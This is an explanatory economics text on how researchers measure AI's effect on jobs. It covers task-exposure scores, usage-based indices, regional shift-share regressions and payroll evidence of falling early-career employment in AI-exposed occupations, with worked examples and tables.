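Economists still use the 2023 β ratings in 2026, though AI has changed a great deal since then. The LLM that Eloundou and colleagues asked their raters to imagine could take in only 2,000 words at a time and knew nothing about recent events. Results on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects, show how quickly such ratings can become outdated. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably when the test came out in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

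Using newer models to update the ratings gives inconsistent results. Lund and colleagues describe an experiment in which Yin, Vu and Persico gave the 2023 instructions to three newer models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. Dominski and Lee had AI models rate tasks at five stages of AI capability, from early machine learning to agents that complete whole projects. For customer service representatives, exposure rose from about 50% with early LLMs to over 80% with later reasoning models. These ratings at least specify which stage of AI they apply to, although they are still a model's estimates.

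Mouchel and colleagues released a new index in November 2026. They had seven openly available models rate 18,796 tasks, assuming an AI system that can browse the web and use ordinary office software. They also gave the models relevant news and research to read. In the version they adjusted to match Claude use, paralegals score 0.86, compared with 0.53 under β, and court reporters score 0.21, compared with 0.96.

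The half credit for tasks that need extra software matters even more than the choice of raters. Under the 2023 ratings, 5.5 million Americans work in occupations that score above 0.5 if such tasks get no credit, 36.2 million if they get half credit, and 74.1 million if they get full credit. The claims assistant scores 0.38, 0.56 and 0.75 under the same three weights. No data can show which weight is right, because that depends on how much credit unbuilt software deserves.

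β is much better at separating office work from physical work than at ranking different kinds of office work. Mouchel and colleagues looked only at tasks that β rates as feasible for AI, and tested whether it gave higher values to those with observed Claude use. Given one task with such use and one without, β would pick the right one about 54% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. Their own index managed 64% to 67%. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) introduces a score based on which tasks AI could learn through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Its correlation with β is about 0.91 across all tasks but only around 0.4 once physically infeasible tasks are removed. So a comparison of programmers with cooks should come out much the same with either score, while a comparison of programmers with accountants could depend heavily on which one an economist picks.

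### One company's users

Usage data are more current, but Claude's users are far from representative of the workforce. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of business use, but only 3.4% of US employment. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs but account for 0.7% of conversations. The mix of usage also changes over time, for instance when Anthropic launches a coding product. Between the first release of usage data and the fifth, 14 months later, 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking.

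To see whether this affects research results, Yin and Ogut estimated the relationship between exposure and employment with ten usage-based scores, keeping the rest of the method the same. The largest estimated job loss was 1.9 times the smallest. In a separate comparison, consumer and business use of Claude gave estimates with opposite signs, although those for business use were not statistically significant. After they reweighted the Claude-based score to match the occupational mix of the whole workforce, the estimated effect shrank by 93% and was no longer statistically significant. The estimate from Copilot, whose users are more typical of the workforce, shrank by 42% and remained significant.

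These results are a good reason to distrust any finding that depends on a single company's data. We are less convinced by the reweighted estimates. The correction moves office clerks and cashiers to the top of the exposure ranking, apparently because there are so many of them. Yin and Ogut acknowledge that it would reduce a score made only of conversation shares to each occupation's share of employment. They also describe observed exposure as weighting tasks by their share of conversations, but in the formula that Mouchel and colleagues give, uses beyond the first 100 add nothing. Programmers' heavy use should therefore inflate the score less than Yin and Ogut suggest. The skew still matters because the tasks of people who rarely use Claude may never reach the 100-use threshold.

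Matching conversations to tasks introduces further errors. Yin and Ogut cite work by Bick and colleagues on ChatGPT, in which over 15% of conversations were assigned to "Edit written materials or documents", although only 1.6% of workers are in occupations that list this task. Even within one company's data, a trend can result from how use is measured. Automated use through Anthropic's API fell sharply between November 2025 and February 2026, but PPC Land attributes this to a change in how workflows were classified. In its report on the February data, Anthropic (2026) explains that its coding product splits a job into many small requests, which are counted as separate tasks.

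Researchers can also ask workers directly. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a survey of about 9,700 Claude users that asked how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Workers in occupations with higher β or observed exposure also tended to report higher shares, which gives some support to both scores. The reported shares were generally above observed exposure and below β. But the respondents were regular Claude users, and about 30% worked in computer and mathematical occupations. Managers made up 23% of respondents, while management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, probably because managers use Claude for other things. In a task-based score, much of that use would count toward other occupations.

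### Average exposure or every task

Both β and observed exposure are averages, and economists disagree about whether an average is the right measure. Suppose AI learns to do everything in the claims assistant's job except inspect property. The high average suggests that the insurer will need far fewer assistants. But if slow inspections were holding up claims, assistants could now spend all day on them, and the insurer might want just as many people. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay by one of the economists behind this argument, traces it to Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model of production, in which one weak link reduces the value of the whole effort. Massenkoff and McCrory note that, on this view, employment might respond only once AI has reached every task in a job. Years of stable employment in a highly exposed occupation would then be poor evidence that it is safe.

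Hampole and colleagues, whom Massenkoff and McCrory also cite, argue that higher average exposure reduces demand for workers. They argue that the reduction is smaller if the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, because workers are then free to do the others.

The effect on workers may also depend on which tasks AI takes over. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) consider an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks to automation. If those tasks required expertise, more people can now do the job, so employment rises while wages stay flat or fall. If they were simple, the remaining work requires more expertise, so wages rise while employment stays flat or falls. An average exposure score is the same in both cases. Massenkoff and McCrory still used the average, for simplicity and because they expect large effects to reach the most exposed workers first.

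### Exposed workers are different in other ways

Just before ChatGPT's release, workers in the most exposed quarter by Massenkoff and McCrory's score earned 47% more than those with zero exposure. They were also more likely to have a graduate degree (17.4% against 4.5%) and to be women (by 16 percentage points). Eloundou and colleagues' ratings show a similar pattern. About a third of workers in occupations that need considerable preparation are in jobs with a β above 0.5, compared with none in occupations that need the least preparation.

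Exposed jobs are also easier to do from home, since an LLM can help most with work done on a computer. An exposure score therefore has the same weakness as the industry shares in the China studies, which also predicted exposure to robots. A fall in demand for graduates or a change in remote work would affect exposed occupations more than others, even if nobody used AI. The pandemic, by contrast, raised unemployment much more among less exposed workers, who were more likely to have to work in person.

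## Applying the import-competition method to AI

The trade method combines a place's mix of industries with the growth of imports in each industry. To study AI, economists can use occupations in place of industries and exposure scores in place of import growth:

AI exposure of a region = sum over occupations of (occupation's share of the region's workers × occupation's exposure score).

Here is the calculation for two invented regions of equal size, an insurance city and a port.

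| Occupations | Score | Insurance city | Port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office support | 0.60 | 30% × 0.60 = 0.180 | 20% × 0.60 = 0.120 |
| Software and finance | 0.70 | 20% × 0.70 = 0.140 | 5% × 0.70 = 0.035 |
| Health and teaching | 0.30 | 25% × 0.30 = 0.075 | 25% × 0.30 = 0.075 |
| Transport, building and factory work | 0.10 | 25% × 0.10 = 0.025 | 50% × 0.10 = 0.050 |
| Regional exposure | | 0.42 | 0.28 |

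The next step is to relate exposure to what happened to employment:

change in a region's employment rate = a + b × regional exposure + other influences.

If the employment rate falls by 0.5 percentage points more in the city than in the port, b is −0.5 / 0.14, or about −0.36 points for every 0.1 of exposure. The term a captures changes common to both regions. With hundreds of regions, economists apply the same logic by estimating b with a regression.

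### How AI differs from imports

The city is only 1.5 times as exposed as the port, while the furniture town in the trade example was three times as exposed as the food town. The gap is smaller because almost every region has clerks, accountants and managers. According to a Brookings review, many highly exposed occupations, such as office administration, are not especially concentrated in particular local labor markets. This may help displaced workers, who could find other openings nearby. But smaller differences between regions make b harder to estimate. Every region is also exposed to some AI, so the port shows what happens with less AI rather than no AI.

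Exposure scores also differ from import growth, which has a date and a dollar value, because they don't measure when or how much workers use AI. An occupation with a β of 0.60 would have the same score even if nobody in it had ever used AI, and the port's exposure stays at 0.28 even if its employers are slow to adopt AI. Economists therefore have to choose a start date, usually the release of ChatGPT, and assume that AI's effects since then have been proportional to the score.

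One way to justify a shift-share design is to show that it uses many independent, as-good-as-random shocks. AI exposure scores fit that argument poorly because they mostly separate desk work from physical work, so hundreds of occupations don't provide hundreds of independent shocks. In Britain, the correlation between an occupation's AI exposure and how easily it can be done from home is 0.82, according to *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025). In the paper's data on online job advertisements by occupation and local authority, advertisements for exposed occupations fell relative to others after ChatGPT's release. But the relationship was already shifting beforehand, and the paper does not attribute the fall to AI.

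The instrument is the hardest part of the method to replace. Autor and colleagues used other rich countries' imports from China, which should not respond to American demand. An economist could use AI adoption in German industries to predict adoption in American ones, which would remove the influence of purely American booms. But both countries went through a pandemic, a shift to remote work and a rise in interest rates within a few years of ChatGPT's release. If these affected the same industries in both places, the economist could not use the German figures to separate their effects from those of AI.

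### Robots and AI before ChatGPT

Acemoglu and Restrepo applied the trade method to industrial robots in a 2020 study of US commuting zones. As in the trade studies, they could measure the shifts, because an industry federation records how many robots each industry installs. They used robot adoption in European industries as the instrument. One more robot per thousand workers reduced a zone's employment rate by about 0.4 percentage points relative to other zones. The robot data cover only 19 broad sectors, which is a weakness because standard tests are especially prone to false positives with so few.

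Nobody keeps a similar count of AI systems. Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, counted the people likely to work on them instead. They identified 19 occupations, including data scientists, programmers and database architects, whose job advertisements often ask for software used in machine learning and data analysis. A zone's AI adoption is the growth in these jobs over a decade, divided by the zone's total employment in 2000. Because a local boom could raise both adoption and employment, they built an instrument from national trends and old local shares:

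instrument for a zone = sum over industries of (industry's share of the zone's workers in 1980 × national growth in AI-related jobs in the industry / industry's US workers in 2000).

The sample covered 722 commuting zones and 188 industries over two decades, 2000 to 2010 and 2010 to 2020. Each percentage point of adoption reduced the share of the population in work by 1.59 points relative to other zones. Adoption averaged only 0.4 points per decade, so without it, the share in work in an average zone would have been about 0.6 points higher at the end of a decade. Low-skill and production workers lost the most, while employment rose among the top tenth of earners and in science and engineering occupations.

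The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. Using the instrument made the estimate almost seven times as large, compared with 3.5 times in the China study. Bonfiglioli and colleagues attribute the increase to local booms that hid the damage. But the instrumented estimate was only −0.67 before they controlled for each zone's initial characteristics and its exposure to Chinese imports and robots. These controls more than doubled the estimate, which suggests that zones with high AI exposure differed from others in ways that also affected employment.

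The instrument is also made from American data, so it could reflect changes in American demand for an industry's products. When Bonfiglioli and colleagues controlled for national employment growth in each zone's industries, the estimate was −1.35. The 19 occupations they count include web developers and computer support staff, many of whom may not work with AI, though counting only data scientists gave similar results.

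Huang (2024), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, measured AI exposure in US commuting zones by combining local employment shares with a national survey of AI use by firms. Huang's instrument, AI adoption in European Union industries, was closer to the original trade instrument. Zones with higher adoption had larger declines in employment between 2010 and 2021. The two studies found effects in the same direction, but both cover a period before ChatGPT, when AI mostly meant prediction and classification software.

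Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022) used online job vacancies from the same era to study US establishments whose tasks were suited to AI. These establishments advertised for more AI skills and reduced their other hiring, but any effect on total employment or wages in exposed occupations and industries was too small to detect.

### An instrument based on universities

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, found a more original instrument and an explanation for the small overall effect. They compared firms, and occupations within firms, rather than regions:

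1. They used résumés from 2010 to 2023 to find the employees who built AI applications at each firm, and language models to extract what those applications did.
2. They matched the applications to the tasks of each occupation, which gave every occupation a separate exposure score at every firm.
3. They predicted each firm's AI adoption from the growth in AI graduates at the universities where it had historically recruited.

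For example, suppose that State Street hires mostly from Boston University and BNY Mellon mostly from Wharton. If Boston University starts to produce more AI graduates, adopting AI becomes cheaper for State Street than for BNY Mellon, for reasons unrelated to how many accountants either bank wants. To predict which jobs AI would affect, Hampole and colleagues multiplied each firm's predicted adoption by each occupation's average exposure to AI at other firms. The instrument would fail if the universities also began to supply better recruits of other kinds, or if they were in regions that were booming for other reasons.

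An increase of one standard deviation in the average AI exposure of an occupation's tasks reduced the occupation's share of its firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years. An equal increase in the concentration of exposure in a few tasks raised the share by about 7.5%, because workers could spend more time on their other tasks. Firms that adopted AI also grew faster and hired more people. Within firms, employment in highly paid, exposed occupations fell by about 3.1% relative to the least exposed occupations. Across the economy, the growth of AI-adopting firms slightly more than offset this decline.

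Food preparation workers lost employment share even though AI can do little of their work, because their employers adopted less AI and grew more slowly. A comparison that treated these workers as unaffected would therefore have missed part of AI's effect. Business, financial and engineering occupations lost the most, nearly 2% of their employment share over five years. These estimates mostly predate generative AI, which could have a different balance of displacement and growth.

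### Comparing industries within states

To study the period since ChatGPT's release, several economists have divided the economy into cells, each covering one industry in one state. With enough cells, they can remove changes that affect a whole state or a whole industry. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* describes how Johnston and Makridis (2026) used this approach for employment at all ages. Output was about 7% higher and employment about 4% higher where exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher. In this case AI seems to have created more work than it displaced, though the estimate would also include the effect of any other advantage that exposed local industries had after 2022.

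Results for young workers are the opposite. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) used the same kind of cells and found a 12% fall in early-career employment in the most exposed quintile. The findings are compatible because people in their early twenties are a small part of the workforce, and an industry can grow while hiring fewer of them.

*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds a comparison with older workers, to remove anything that affects exposed industries at every age:

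triple difference = (young exposed − young other) − (older exposed − older other).

The two terms are the changes in log employment for workers aged 22 to 24 and for workers aged 35 to 44. The result is −0.178, so young workers in exposed industries had fallen behind by about 16%. To see whether chance could explain this, the paper reassigned the exposure scores among industries at random 999 times. About 1 reassignment in 500 produced a gap this large when any industry could receive any other's score, and about 1 in 8 did when industries could only swap scores within their broad sector.

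The evidence comes largely from differences between broad sectors, such as finance and construction. There is much weaker evidence that the more exposed industries did worse than others in the same sector. This limits how much of the difference we can attribute to AI, because sectors also differ in their sensitivity to interest rates and in how much they hired during the pandemic.

### States and regions with more AI use

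If AI is reducing employment among young workers, the losses should be larger where people use it more. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for this pattern in ADP's monthly payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million US workers. They divided each state's use of Claude by its labor force and sorted the states into four tiers by the result. In the top tier, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 19% between November 2022 and June 2026. The fall was smallest in the bottom tier.

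This 19% is a fall in the number employed. The study's best-known result happens to be 19% too, but it is a kept-pace shortfall, meaning that employment of exposed young workers nationwide is 19% lower than it would be if it had grown at the same rate as employment of less exposed young workers.

The state pattern is what we would expect if AI were responsible, but it is weak evidence. The usage data were released in February 2026, after most of the decline had happened. Programmers also make up a large share of Claude's users, so the states that lead in usage may be those with large technology industries, which cut back after hiring heavily in the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the comparison as descriptive, not causal.

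They also compared the four Census regions. The gap in the table is the change for the most exposed quintile minus the change for the least exposed. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

| Region | Most exposed, ages 22–25 | Gap (percentage points) | Least exposed, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | −21% | −26 | +5% |
| Northeast | −13% | −26 | +13% |
| Midwest | −9% | −14 | +5% |
| South | −7% | −16 | +9% |

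The gap is the same in the West and the Northeast, but exposed young workers lost far more jobs in the West. In the Northeast, half of the gap comes from growth in the least exposed occupations. A monitoring agency would need both columns, because a government might respond differently to falling employment in one group than to rising employment in another.

The gap appears in every region, so a slump confined to Silicon Valley can't explain all of it. The differences between regions are less certain. In the corresponding regressions, the estimate is −25.6 points for the West and −13.9 for the Midwest. If the two samples are independent, the standard errors imply a margin of error of about 13 points on the difference, slightly more than the 11.7-point difference between the estimates.

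### Why regional gaps don't add up to a national loss

In the example at the start of this section, the employment rate fell by 0.5 percentage points more in the insurance city than in the port. That gap is consistent with at least three national outcomes. All figures are changes in the employment rate, in percentage points.

| Effect of AI | Insurance city | Port | Gap | National average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
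| Employment falls in proportion to exposure | −1.50 | −1.00 | −0.50 | −1.25 |
| The same, but higher productivity adds 1.25 points everywhere | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.50 | 0 |
| The same as the first, but lower consumer spending costs 1 more point everywhere | −2.50 | −2.00 | −0.50 | −2.25 |

The regression gives the same b in all three cases. The term a includes the effects that AI has everywhere, along with those of interest rates, immigration and everything else that changed nationally. Multiplying b by average exposure, as Autor and colleagues did for imports, gives −0.5 / 0.14 × 0.35 = −1.25, which is right only in the first case.

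The correction can be large. Through trade, robots in one zone make goods cheaper in others. When Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model to account for this, their estimate for robots fell from about 0.4 points to about 0.2. Bonfiglioli and colleagues likewise warn against treating their 0.6-point figure as an estimate of what would have happened without AI.

A relative effect close to zero is just as hard to interpret. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) assumes that employment falls in proportion to an occupation's AI use, and works backward from published estimates to the amount of displacement they imply. For employment growth in 686 US occupations from May 2022 to May 2025, its displacement factor is 0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.54, where a negative factor means that AI created jobs. The data are compatible with a modest gain,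 no effect, or displacement three times the central estimate. The calculation still needs an assumption about what happened in occupations that use no AI.

One rough way to estimate the national effect is to look at the size of the affected group. Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a note from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, found that employment declines were correlated with AI exposure only among younger workers, and concluded that AI had probably only slightly affected aggregate unemployment. This approach is a reasonable guide to scale, but it assumes that AI has had no common effect on everyone else.

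### Models of the whole labor market

Economists can also model the common effects directly. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) built a model in which AI changes tasks, workers choose occupations and learn new skills, and wages adjust across the whole economy. If AI makes a job easier, for instance, people who previously lacked the skills can compete for it, which may lower pay for those already doing it. They found that AI reduces wage inequality in this way. Such a model can estimate the national effect, but the estimate depends on assumptions, such as how quickly people retrain, that regional comparisons don't test.

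Two economists at the Federal Reserve Board took a more statistical approach. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, worked from the rates at which people lose and find jobs. If a fraction s of employed people lose their jobs each month and a fraction f of unemployed people find one, the unemployment rate settles where the two flows are equal:

unemployment rate = s / (s + f).

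Suppose exposed workers make up 40% of the labor force, and each month 1% of those employed lose their jobs and 24% of those unemployed find one. Their unemployment rate then settles at 1 / 25 = 4.0%. If AI makes employers more reluctant to hire and the job-finding rate falls to 21%, exposed workers' unemployment rate rises to 1 / 22 = 4.5%, without any increase in layoffs. If nothing changes for other workers, the national rate rises by about 0.2 percentage points.

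Ahn and Carollo grouped workers in the CPS by AI exposure and by how often job advertisements for their kind of work mention AI skills. They estimated the long-run trend in each group's flows, removing the effects of the business cycle, and put the trends into the formula. Job-finding rates had fallen more for workers who scored high on both measures than for others, while job-loss rates differed little. They estimate that the natural rate of unemployment, the rate that remains without a boom or a recession, has risen by about 0.2 percentage points since LLMs arrived, or about 340,000 people in a labor force of 170 million. A separate calculation, based on how unequal people's chances of finding a job have become, put the contribution of LLMs at 0.1 to 0.15 points.

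This method covers the whole labor force and uses each group's own unemployment rate, so it includes changes that a comparison between groups would cancel out. A worker who moves from an exposed job to a less exposed one no longer counts as both a loss and a gain. But the model has only two states, employed and unemployed, so it misses people who stop looking for work. It also can't establish that AI caused the change in the trends. Ahn and Carollo say their estimate has considerable uncertainty, and note that job-finding rates for the most affected workers have recently shown signs of recovery.

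## What payroll records show about young workers

Household surveys reach too few people to track a group as small as accountants in their early twenties. Payroll companies have monthly records on millions of workers, including their age, job title, employer and pay. The best-known evidence that AI is displacing young workers comes from one of these companies, ADP, whose records Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen analyzed in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*.

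Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues released the study in August 2025 and have revised it since. The August 2026 version reports that employment among AI-exposed workers aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment among less exposed workers. It reports no widespread job losses across the economy.

### The firms and workers in the sample

ADP runs payroll for firms that employ over 26 million Americans. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a subset of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. The November 2025 version of their study includes 250,000 to 350,000 workers aged 22 to 25 each month, several times the number of employed people of all ages in the CPS sample.

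Brynjolfsson and colleagues include a firm only if they have its records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Without this rule, a bank that switched to ADP in 2024 would seem to have created thousands of jobs that year. But this fixed set of firms, called a balanced panel, leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period, so a start-up founded in 2023 is missing even if it hires many junior programmers. Firms that survive also tend to grow faster. Employment in the panel rose by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, twice the 3.1% growth in all US nonfarm payrolls. When they let firms enter and leave the sample, total employment fell by 3.7%, but the pattern by age and exposure was similar.

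The panel has proportionally more manufacturers and wholesalers than the national economy, fewer shops and restaurants, and hardly any firms with fewer than ten employees. It also has a larger share of workers in exposed occupations than national surveys do.

ADP matches more than 7,000 standard job titles to official occupation codes, and the economists rank those occupations by their AI exposure, β. Job titles are missing for about 30% of the sample. The 2025 versions left these workers out. The 2026 version fills each gap with the worker's most recent known occupation or, if there is none, the next one, and excludes only workers whose occupation is still unknown. For example, a woman with no job title in November 2022 who first appears as a paralegal the following March counts as a paralegal in both months.

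This choice changes the measured fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed quintile. The fall was 8% when the economists didn't fill in missing occupations, 7% when they copied only earlier occupations, and 12% when they also copied later ones. Part of the difference probably arises because June 2026 is the last month in the data, so it has no later occupations to copy from. Copying backward can therefore add workers to the November 2022 count but not to the June 2026 count, which makes any fall look larger. The same should happen in every quintile, so it should distort the gap between quintiles less than it distorts the fall itself.

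### Where the 19% comes from

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the two most exposed quintiles with the other three. The exposed group includes customer service representatives, accountants, software developers and lawyers. The less exposed group includes nurses, truck drivers, cooks and cleaners. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the exposed group and grew by about 10% in the less exposed group. Exposed employment therefore ended at 0.89 of its starting level, when keeping pace would have taken it to 1.10:

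kept-pace shortfall = 1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 1 − 0.81 = 19%.

About 57% of workers in this age group were in exposed occupations at the start. The table applies the percentages to 100 young workers.

| | November 2022 | June 2026 | June 2026, if exposed jobs had kept pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 57 | 50.7 | 62.7 |
| Less exposed | 43 | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Total | 100 | 98.0 | 110.0 |

The shortfall is 12 jobs, or 19% of 62.7. Only 6.3 of those jobs existed in 2022 and have since disappeared, while the other 5.7 were never added.

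The 19% shortfall compares the number of jobs held by two successive sets of young people. Someone who was 24 in November 2022 was 27 or 28 by June 2026 and had moved into an older group. The figure therefore does not mean that 19% of young workers in exposed occupations lost their jobs.

It also depends on the assumption that exposed employment would otherwise have grown by 10%. Suppose instead that everyone whom AI kept out of an exposed job took a less exposed one. AI would then have changed the mix of jobs but not the total, and without it exposed and less exposed employment might both have shrunk by 2%, like employment in the age group as a whole. Exposed employment would then be only 9% lower because of AI (0.89 / 0.98 = 0.91). Any relative effect counts such workers twice, as a loss in one group and a gain in the other, and payroll records can't show how many there were.

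### How the loss disappears in the total

Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample fell by only 1.9%, because growth in occupations less exposed to AI offset most of the decline in more exposed ones. Employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11% among those aged 35 to 40.

The loss is barely visible in the figures for all ages. Of every 1,000 workers in the sample, roughly 70 are aged 22 to 25, and about 40 of those are in exposed occupations. An 11% fall in that group's employment removes four to five jobs, while the sample as a whole gained 63 jobs per 1,000 over the same period. Even in the most exposed quintile, total employment grew by about 4%.

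### Estimates by age

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also calculated how much employment changed in each occupation and compared the most exposed quintile with the least exposed. They did this for the main panel and for a smaller panel of firms with records going back to January 2018, which lets them study earlier trends. The table shows the gaps in percentage points, with 95% margins of error calculated from their standard errors.

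| Age | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 (±7.1) | −19.3 (±6.5) |
| 26–30 | −4.8 (±6.5) | −7.4 (±5.5) |
| 31–34 | −1.4 (±5.9) | −3.0 (±5.5) |
| 35–40 | +0.1 (±6.1) | −3.2 (±5.1) |
| 41–49 | +3.1 (±6.3) | +1.7 (±4.7) |
| 50 and over | −0.9 (±5.7) | −1.7 (±4.5) |

The gap among the youngest workers is far too large to be chance. It also extends beyond programmers. Excluding computer occupations changes the gap from −19.3 to −19.0, and excluding technology firms changes it to −16.6. Employment of young workers rose in about 60% of the least exposed occupations but in only 30% of the most exposed.

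The difference between age groups is useful evidence because a fall in demand for an occupation such as accounting should affect workers of all ages. But the boundary at age 26 is less sharp than the study's headline suggests. Workers aged 26 to 30 also have a statistically significant gap in the larger panel, and in both panels when the comparison uses the second most exposed quintile. Many of them were 22 to 25 when the divergence began. If those who missed a first job never catch up, the gap in this group should widen over the next few years.

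### Fewer hires rather than more exits

Because the records identify both worker and employer, Brynjolfsson and colleagues could measure hires and separations directly. They counted a hire when a worker appeared on a firm's payroll after being absent the month before, and a separation when a worker on the payroll one month was absent the next. They added up each over twelve months and divided the total by the group's employment a year earlier.

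Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 at all ages and levels of exposure. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed quintile as in the least exposed one. A wave of layoffs would instead have raised separations in exposed jobs. The employment gap comes from hiring rates, which diverged after 2022. The rates at which workers aged into an older group or moved between more and less exposed occupations changed too little to explain the gap.

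Hiring can fall without displacement, because firms need fewer replacements when fewer people leave. Suppose 400 of a group's 1,000 workers leave each year and firms hire 400 more. If departures and hires both drop to 300, hiring has fallen by a quarter but employment is the same. Employment shrinks only if hiring falls below departures, to 250 for example. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that firms had cut hiring below the replacement level for exposed young workers but not for other groups.

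A general hiring slowdown could contribute to this result. Exposed jobs are more likely to require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later and depend on being hired at that age. But the gap is similar in occupations that employ few graduates, and a noisier version of it appears among workers aged 18 to 21.

The evidence that layoffs did not rise is weaker than the evidence that hiring fell. The separation rate combines layoffs with resignations, and people resign less when other jobs are scarce, so layoffs of young workers could have risen while total separations fell.

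### Where AI does the work

If AI is responsible, young workers should do worst where people hand whole tasks to it. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Anthropic Economic Index, which separates automated from complementary use of Claude, and estimated

change in an occupation's employment = a + b₁ × automated use + b₂ × complementary use + b₃ × overall use.

They measured each kind of use in standard deviations. For workers aged 22 to 25, b₁ was about −0.10. This means that if two occupations had the same complementary and overall use, but one had automated use one standard deviation higher, the change in young workers' employment was about 10 percentage points lower in that occupation. The estimate shrank steadily with age, to −0.04 for ages 26 to 30 and −0.01 for those over 50. Newer usage data gave −0.08 for the youngest group. Complementary use had no detectable relationship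 with employment for young workers and a small positive one for workers in their forties.

This pattern fits AI replacing junior work better than a simple ranking by exposure does, since there is no obvious reason a general slump in office jobs would follow how people use Claude. Still, the measure of complementary use is crude. In the March 2025 data, general maintenance workers and registered nurses ranked among the occupations with the most complementary use. Steady employment in such jobs may mean only that AI can't do most of the work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly answer this objection by getting similar results after dropping occupations with little Claude use. The usage data also come from 2025 and 2026, after much of the decline, and cover only one company's users.

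### Codified and tacit knowledge

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI affects young workers more because more of their knowledge is codified, meaning that it is documented and can be learned from courses and manuals. Experienced workers have more tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and is hard to write down. A new accountant knows the rules for recording a lease, which an LLM has also learned from textbooks. A colleague with twenty years' experience may also know which of a client's managers tends to report sales too early. AI can substitute for what the new accountant knows, and may make the experienced colleague more productive.

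Researchers had an AI model, GPT-5.4-mini, read 7,514 job descriptions and rate from 1 to 10 how much each job relied on codified and on tacit knowledge. They then averaged the ratings by occupation. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely heavily on tacit knowledge.

After controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the result for older workers holds up, but the result for young workers is no longer statistically significant. Jobs that use codified knowledge are mostly jobs for graduates, so this test can't distinguish the effect of AI from a weakness in graduate hiring that has some other cause.

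Experience seems to protect workers without degrees less than graduates. In occupations with few graduates, the gap between workers more and less exposed to AI extends up to age 30, possibly because these jobs offer less tacit knowledge to learn.

Firms might also stop hiring juniors even if AI could do senior and junior work equally well. In the November 2025 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues noted that cutting hiring may be easier than dismissing existing staff, and that firms have little incentive to train people who might leave. AI may let experienced workers oversee more work.

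### Little change in base pay

A fall in demand for young workers could also lower their pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay, adjusted for inflation, grew at similar rates across age groups and levels of exposure to AI. This comparison could hide a fall in pay, because when firms hire fewer beginners, the young workers who remain have been there longer and earn more, which raises the average.

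They therefore looked separately at two groups:

- Among people who stayed with the same firm, base pay grew more slowly in exposed occupations, but at all ages and by much less than the gap in employment.
- Among young people starting a new job, base pay had no clear relationship with exposure.

Pay may be slow to adjust because employers are reluctant to cut it. AI may also be reducing demand for some skills and raising it for others, with little net effect on pay so far.

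Base pay leaves out bonuses, overtime, commissions, shares and tips. These make up the largest part of earnings in the highly paid occupations most exposed to AI, so employers could be cutting total pay without any change in the data. Starting pay is recorded only for people who were hired. If firms have become choosier, stable starting pay could mean that they now get better candidates for the same money. The averages also leave out the pay lost by people whom none of these employers hired.

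### Why the headline went from 13% to 16% to 19%

The three published figures look like a steady deterioration, but they do not all measure the same thing.

| Version | Data through | Headline | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Most against least exposed quintile, within firms |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Most against least exposed quintile, within firms |
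| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | Two most exposed quintiles against other three, all firms together |

In the first version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a 13% relative decline after controlling for changes that affected a whole firm. For each age group, they modeled employment in every firm, exposure quintile and month:

log of expected employment = firm-and-quintile term + firm-and-month term + γ for that quintile and month.

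The firm-and-quintile term accounts for the firm's usual mix of jobs, and the firm-and-month term removes anything that changes the firm's employment by the same proportion in every quintile. γ is the remaining gap within the firm relative to the least exposed quintile. For example, if a software company cuts its young programmers from 100 to 80 and its young cleaners from 10 to 8, both groups shrink by 20% and there is no gap. If a hospital cuts its young billing clerks from 100 to 90 while increasing its young health aides from 200 to 220, employment of clerks falls by 18% relative to employment of aides.

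The 2025 headlines seem to overstate these estimates slightly. The November estimate was a decline of 15 log points, which is 14% (e^−0.15 = 0.86), not 16%. The economists may have used the formula for an increase, which gives 16%. The 2026 revision gives the first estimate as 11.7 log points, which is a decline of 11%, not 13%.

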